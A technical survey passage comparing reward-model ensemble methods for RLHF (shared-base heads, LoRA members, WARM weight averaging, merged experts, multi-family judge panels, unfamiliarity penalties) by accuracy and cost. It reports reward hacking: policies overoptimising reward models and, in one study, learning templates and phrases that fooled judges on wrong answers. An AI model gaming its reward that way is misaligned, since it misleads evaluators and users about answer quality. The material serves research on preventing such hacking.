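On paper, the three heads should differ less than three seeds would. All heads read the same features $h$, so two of them can disagree only by

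$$r_i - r_j = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h$$

and a concept that $h$ represents badly misleads them all. The shared features also depend less on chance. If training averages the heads' losses, the preferred answer's features move along the average of the $w_i$, in which the random starts partly cancel. With three heads, the random part of that average is about 58% as large as in a single head.

Three heads may have matched three separate models because the separate models were too alike for the difference to show. In the T5 experiments, ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds achieved only 21 to 60% of the best-of-n improvement of ensembles with different pretraining seeds. The match therefore shows that heads provide a seed ensemble's benefit with fewer resources, but that benefit may be small. Testing an ensemble of separately pretrained models in the same way would show how much improvement both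 methods miss. Another possibility is that sharing features hurt the three-headed model, but its shorter training made up for this by giving it less chance to memorise individual labels. A model with one head, trained for one pass through the data, would be a control for this.

Ahmed and colleagues stopped at three heads because they understood earlier work to show no gain from four or five, although Coste and colleagues had found that a fourth member helped noticeably. Extra heads add almost nothing to a model's size. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, the model took up 9.34 gigabytes on disk with ten heads, the same as with one.

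Adding more heads may not help much. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) tested between 10 and 100 heads on a reward model that scores the steps of a solution. On four benchmarks of questions about images, best-of-16 accuracy averaged 56.1% with 10 heads and 56.6% with 100. The standard deviation between training seeds was 0.4 to 1.3 points on individual benchmarks. Each head also included a random network. The heads became too similar when this network's weight was too small, and its random output overwhelmed the learned reward when the weight was too large.

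### LoRA members

LoRA lets members differ below the head without copying the whole model. Each of its small additions to a weight matrix is a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared this with separate models and with shared-base heads. If the base has $M$ weights, a head $L$ and an adapter (one member's set of additions) $D$, then $k$ members need

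$$k(M+L) \;\text{(separate)}, \qquad M + kL \;\text{(heads)}, \qquad M + k(L+D) \;\text{(LoRA)}$$

Three separate reward models with 7 billion parameters each take about 40 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision. If the members share one base model and differ only in their LoRA adapters or their output heads, they take about 14. LoRA doesn't reduce scoring time, because each adapter changes the features computed inside the network and every member therefore needs its own pass. Members that differ only in their heads can share a single pass.

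Zhang and colleagues built all their reward models from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and averaged the scores of three members. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with those of a GPT-3 baseline. In best-of-n with 50 to 200 answers, every ensemble beat a single reward model. Separate models and LoRA members did best, ahead of shared-base heads. This ranking conflicts with the result of Ahmed and colleagues, who used PPO rather than best-of-n and took the members' minimum score rather than the mean.

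With PPO, three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models were too large to load. On a benchmark of two-turn questions, LoRA members scored an average of 4.35 out of 10 and shared-base heads 4.20, but the printed uncertainties are 0.12 and 0.10, so the gap could easily be chance. The same table gives 4.16 for separate models, which is hard to reconcile with their being too large to load. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean reward made no significant difference, so the gains came from averaging.

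The LoRA members were also trained differently. LoRA alone worked badly on a base that had never predicted rewards, so Zhang and colleagues first trained the whole base with several heads on AlpacaFarm's simulated preferences, then trained the adapters on its human preferences. The LoRA members therefore shared part of their reward training as well as their pretraining, yet they did as well in best-of-n as models trained separately from the start. Either the human labels in the last stage made up for the lost variety, or separate reward training would have added little variety.

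Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that random starts alone left five LoRA members too similar for their spread to be useful. Their remedy was to push the adapters apart during training. They stacked the members' $A$ matrices into one tall matrix and rewarded a high value of

$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert_*}{\lVert A\rVert_F} = \frac{\sum_j s_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j s_j^2}}$$

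where the singular values $s_j$ measure how strongly the stacked matrix uses each of its independent directions. If all five members have the same $A$ matrix of rank $m$, the ratio is at most $\sqrt{m}$. If they use entirely separate directions with equal strength, it is $\sqrt{5m}$, or 2.24 times as large.

This term acts on the members' weights, but members with different weights can still give the same scores. Zhai and colleagues also apply the preference loss only to the mean score of the five members, whereas the seed recipe requires each member to fit the data. If one member adds any function of the answer to its score and another subtracts the same function, the mean stays the same, and so does the loss. The members can therefore disagree even about answers on which the data are clear, and the size of their disagreement may not reflect what the data leave uncertain.

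On assistant replies, reward models based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an accuracy of 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model, 71.0% for ordinary LoRA members and 72.0% for diversified LoRA members. On Reddit summaries, with a much smaller OPT model, the figures were 69.4%, 69.7% and 69.7%, in the same order.

The diversity term had a clearer effect on the spread during reinforcement learning. Among ordinary LoRA members, the spread rose steeply until the policy's KL divergence reached about 50, so it hardly distinguished good answers from the overoptimised ones that came later. Among diversified members, it rose gradually throughout. On the summaries, a policy trained on the diversified members' mean still overoptimised, but subtracting their standard deviation from the mean eliminated the decline in gold-model score across four seeds. This supports Coste and colleagues' finding that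 a penalty matters in PPO, though the conditions were similarly favourable because the gold model had also supplied the labels. The full method beat a single fully fine-tuned reward model on both tasks, but that comparison does not show how much the diversity term adds to changing seeds alone. In language models, directly rewarding disagreement produced mostly new errors.

*RewardUQ*, the main later test of LoRA members, used models of only up to 4 billion parameters because larger ones required too much compute. It trained no policies, so the evidence for the claims about PPO still appears to come from the 2024 experiments.

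### Averaging the weights

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of several reward models instead of their scores, producing one network that takes no more compute to run than a single member. The members were trained on the data in different orders, with slightly different learning rates and dropout rates. In some tests they also started from different checkpoints of the instruction training that preceded reward modelling.

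Averaging weights works only if the members stay close together. Write member $i$'s weights as $\bar\phi + \delta_i$, where $\bar\phi$ is the average and the deviations $\delta_i$ sum to zero. For one answer,

$$r(\bar\phi+\delta_i) \approx r(\bar\phi) + g\cdot\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top H\,\delta_i$$

where $g$ holds the first derivatives of the score at $\bar\phi$ and $H$ the second. Averaging over the members cancels the middle term, which leaves

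$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r(\bar\phi+\delta_i) - r(\bar\phi) \approx \frac{1}{2k}\sum_i \delta_i^\top H\,\delta_i, \qquad s^2 \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (g\cdot\delta_i)^2$$

If the distance between the members' weights doubles, the standard deviation of their scores also doubles, but the gap between their average score and the score from a model with their averaged weights quadruples. A disagreement penalty needs a large standard deviation, while weight averaging needs that gap to be small.

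When members' weights are farther apart, averaging them can produce a useless model. For example, suppose a tiny network computes $r = w\,b\,x$ from an input $x$. The weights $w = b = 1$ and $w = b = -1$ give identical scores, but their average is $w = b = 0$, which scores every input zero. Ramé and colleagues guard against such failures by starting every member from the same pretrained model. They also first train one head on frozen features and copy it to every member, which removes the variety that comes from random heads in the seed recipe.

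In the approximation above, weight averaging gives the same scores as score averaging with less computation. Ramé and colleagues found that it did somewhat better on unfamiliar summaries. Their proposed explanation uses a simplified model with independent features. If a training run learns a feature with probability $p$, averaging many runs' scores gives the feature a weight proportional to $p$. Averaging their weights gives $p^2$, because the feature must survive in both the head and the layers below it. A feature that 90% of runs learn keeps a weight of 0.81, and one that 20% learn keeps 0.04. When they swapped a quarter of the training labels, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the averaged scores did.

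A feature that every run learns has $p = 1$, so averaging does not weaken it. Weight averaging therefore removes errors specific to single runs but keeps the errors they share. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that if every member relies on summary length, WARM probably will too. Merging also leaves only one model, so there is no spread between members' scores to penalise.

The main experiment trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the control. Averaging more models delayed the fall in the control reward. With two members, averaging weights gave significantly better results than averaging scores. Memory limits kept score averaging to two members, while weight averaging (WARM) used up to ten. The policy trained with six averaged models won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained on the best single reward model. The language model that judged these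 comparisons had also labelled the training data, so its biases would count as quality.

Two later papers, each promoting a rival method, reported less favourable results for WARM. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and found that WARM reduced the decline in win rate under PPO, but reshaping the scores of a single reward model led to a higher final win rate. *PIRA* (2025) reports that its single reward model, which averages scores over several evaluation instructions, was generally more accurate than WARM.

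*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM on a bias that every reward model in the comparison rewarded. Under PPO, the share of biased answers rose with all three types of reward model, but much faster with WARM than with the other two. In best-of-n, drawing more answers increased the bias almost equally for all three. This is what the $p^2$ argument predicts for a bias that every training run learns.

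### Merging experts inside one reward model

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create variety within a single network. They make eight copies, called experts, of part of each layer. One expert processes every token with a fixed weight of 0.75. A router picks two, four or six of the other seven for each token, so the experts train on different tokens and become less alike. After training the network on preferences, Fu and Xue average the experts to produce an ordinary reward model, using 1,000 preference pairs to set the seven experts' weights in the average.

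They compared this with ensembles of four seeds and with WARM, all built on the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama. PPO ran for 3,000 steps with the KL weight of 0.01 that had worked for Coste and colleagues. With four or six routed experts, the merged model generally reached higher gold scores than WARM or any of the seed ensembles. They then had GPT-4.1 nano compare the policies' answers. The table gives the results with six routed experts.

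| Opponent | Merged model wins | Tie | Merged model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Four seeds, mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Four seeds, minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Four seeds, variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

The merged models' advantage over the mean of four seeds is small, and with four routed experts the merged model lost to the mean more often than it won (17.1% against 11.8%). The mean also held up better than either conservative rule, so penalising the seeds' disagreement seems to have added nothing here. The merged models still showed some overoptimisation, as their gold scores also declined after a peak.

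Some of the accuracy figures cast doubt on the baselines. The single TinyLlama reward model agreed with human labels on 44.6% of comparisons between helpful replies, which is worse than guessing, and its accuracy barely varied across three seeds. Averaging four models trained with different seeds gave 55.0%. Averaging models that are consistently below 50% would not normally raise accuracy above 50%, so the ensemble's members probably differed from the single model in something besides the seed.

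### Judges from different model families

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* used a panel of four judges with different base models: the policy itself and three outside models. The reward rose more smoothly than when the policy was its only judge, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as the policy learned to use reasoning templates that most of the judges endorsed even when the solutions were wrong.

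The experiment averaged the judges' log-probabilities of "Yes", which sharply lowers the score when even one judge gives "Yes" a very low probability. If three judges give it 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 75%, but averaging the logarithms produces the same score as if all four had given it 31%. A template that fooled only some of the judges would have earned little reward, so the collapse suggests that these four models shared the weakness, despite their different developers and training data. In the version with a single judge, the exploits included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" and endless repetition of the final answer. The paper attributes them to acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever is asserted.

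Showing the policy some correct answers worked better than adding three judges. When the policy judged itself but saw the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it fell only slightly. This is consistent with Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone cannot reveal an error that the judges share. Few tasks without automatic checks have known answers, but a small number of careful human judgements might serve the same purpose.

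Afrin and Shihab also show that reward models from different families can disagree sharply, which is a practical difficulty for panels. Two such models, held back to measure quality, ranked answers to mathematics problems somewhat alike (a rank correlation of 0.42) but tended to rank answers to open-ended prompts in opposite orders (−0.21). Disagreement that large does not show which model is right, and a rule that penalises it could reject good answers as readily as bad ones. Compared with single models, their panel of five public reward models clearly reduced how much the chosen answer's score overstated its quality. It improved quality itself only slightly, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.3 to 5.8 percentage points.

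### Penalising unfamiliar answers

If all members share an error, a penalty can still catch it by asking whether the answer resembles anything the reward model knows, instead of whether the members agree. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with one reward model and one small extra network. They sample ordinary answers from the policy and train the small network to predict the reward model's internal features on them. The network predicts well on answers of the usual kind and badly on strange ones, so its error measures unfamiliarity:

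$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

Here $T$ stands for the reward model's features and $P$ for the small network's prediction of them. The training needs prompts but no preference labels.

The tests used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy. The small network learned only from answers to the training problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell of the table gives the best accuracy at any number of samples, then the accuracy at best-of-512.

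| Test | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and reduced the decline on the two tests whose problems the small network had never seen. Training the small network to predict the features of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's worked less well, with a best final accuracy on GSM8K of only 74.9%. Larger predictor networks had about half the error of small ones but gave lower final accuracy, apparently because they also predicted strange answers well.

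On the two harder tests, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward worked best, which suggests that the result may not generalise to open-ended tasks. When a problem has one correct answer, the typical answer is often right, and a response that ignores the required format is both unusual and likely to be marked wrong. One of Yu and colleagues' two worked examples is a long, wrong solution that ignores the format. For an essay or a piece of advice, the most typical response may be dull, and an excellent one may look unfamiliar.

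Yu and colleagues did not compare their method with a seed ensemble in these tests. The closest comparison is Dai and colleagues' PPO experiment, where lowering the value of text unlike the reward model's training answers worked better than taking the minimum score from a seed ensemble. The Bayesian head in *RewardUQ* also measures unfamiliarity. Measures of disagreement and unfamiliarity both still miss errors on familiar text. If people slightly overvalue ordinary long answers, the ensemble members will agree about those answers, and the answers will not look unusual.

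### What each method costs

In the table, $k$ is the number of members, and storage is measured in copies of the base model.

| Method | What varies | Stored for scoring | Network passes per answer | Gives a spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seeds | Head start, data order | $k$ copies | $k$ | Yes |
| Heads on a shared base | Head start | 1 copy | 1 | Yes |
| LoRA members | Adapter and head starts | 1 copy and $k$ adapters | $k$ | Yes |
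| WARM | Data order, settings, sometimes checkpoint | 1 copy | 1 | No |
| Merged experts | Text that each expert sees | 1 copy | 1 | No |
| Mixed families | Everything, including developer | $k$ different models | $k$ | Yes |
| Unfamiliarity penalty | Nothing (one reward model) | 1 copy and a predictor | 1, plus the predictor's | No, but gives a warning |

WARM trains all its members before merging them, so it saves no training compute compared with a seed ensemble. LoRA reduces the number of weights that need training. In Zhai and colleagues' version, that number is 1.25% of the total in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, though computing the diversity term takes extra time. Assembling a panel from different model families can take little compute if the reward models are already published, but their scores need a common scale before they are averaged. Separate pretraining would add $k$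 pretraining runs to the first row of the table.

Fu and Xue compared running times on TinyLlama. Training took about one hour for a single reward model, two for their merged model and four for an ensemble of four seeds. Scoring a batch of 32 answers took 0.38 seconds with the single or the merged model and 1.54 seconds with the ensemble. This fourfold slowdown recurs throughout PPO. A developer with enough compute for the ensemble could instead run one reward model about four times as large. In the T5 experiments on Reddit summaries, a single larger model beat an ensemble of smaller models trained from different seeds, but the studies of these alternatives mostly keep the base model's size fixed and don't test that option.
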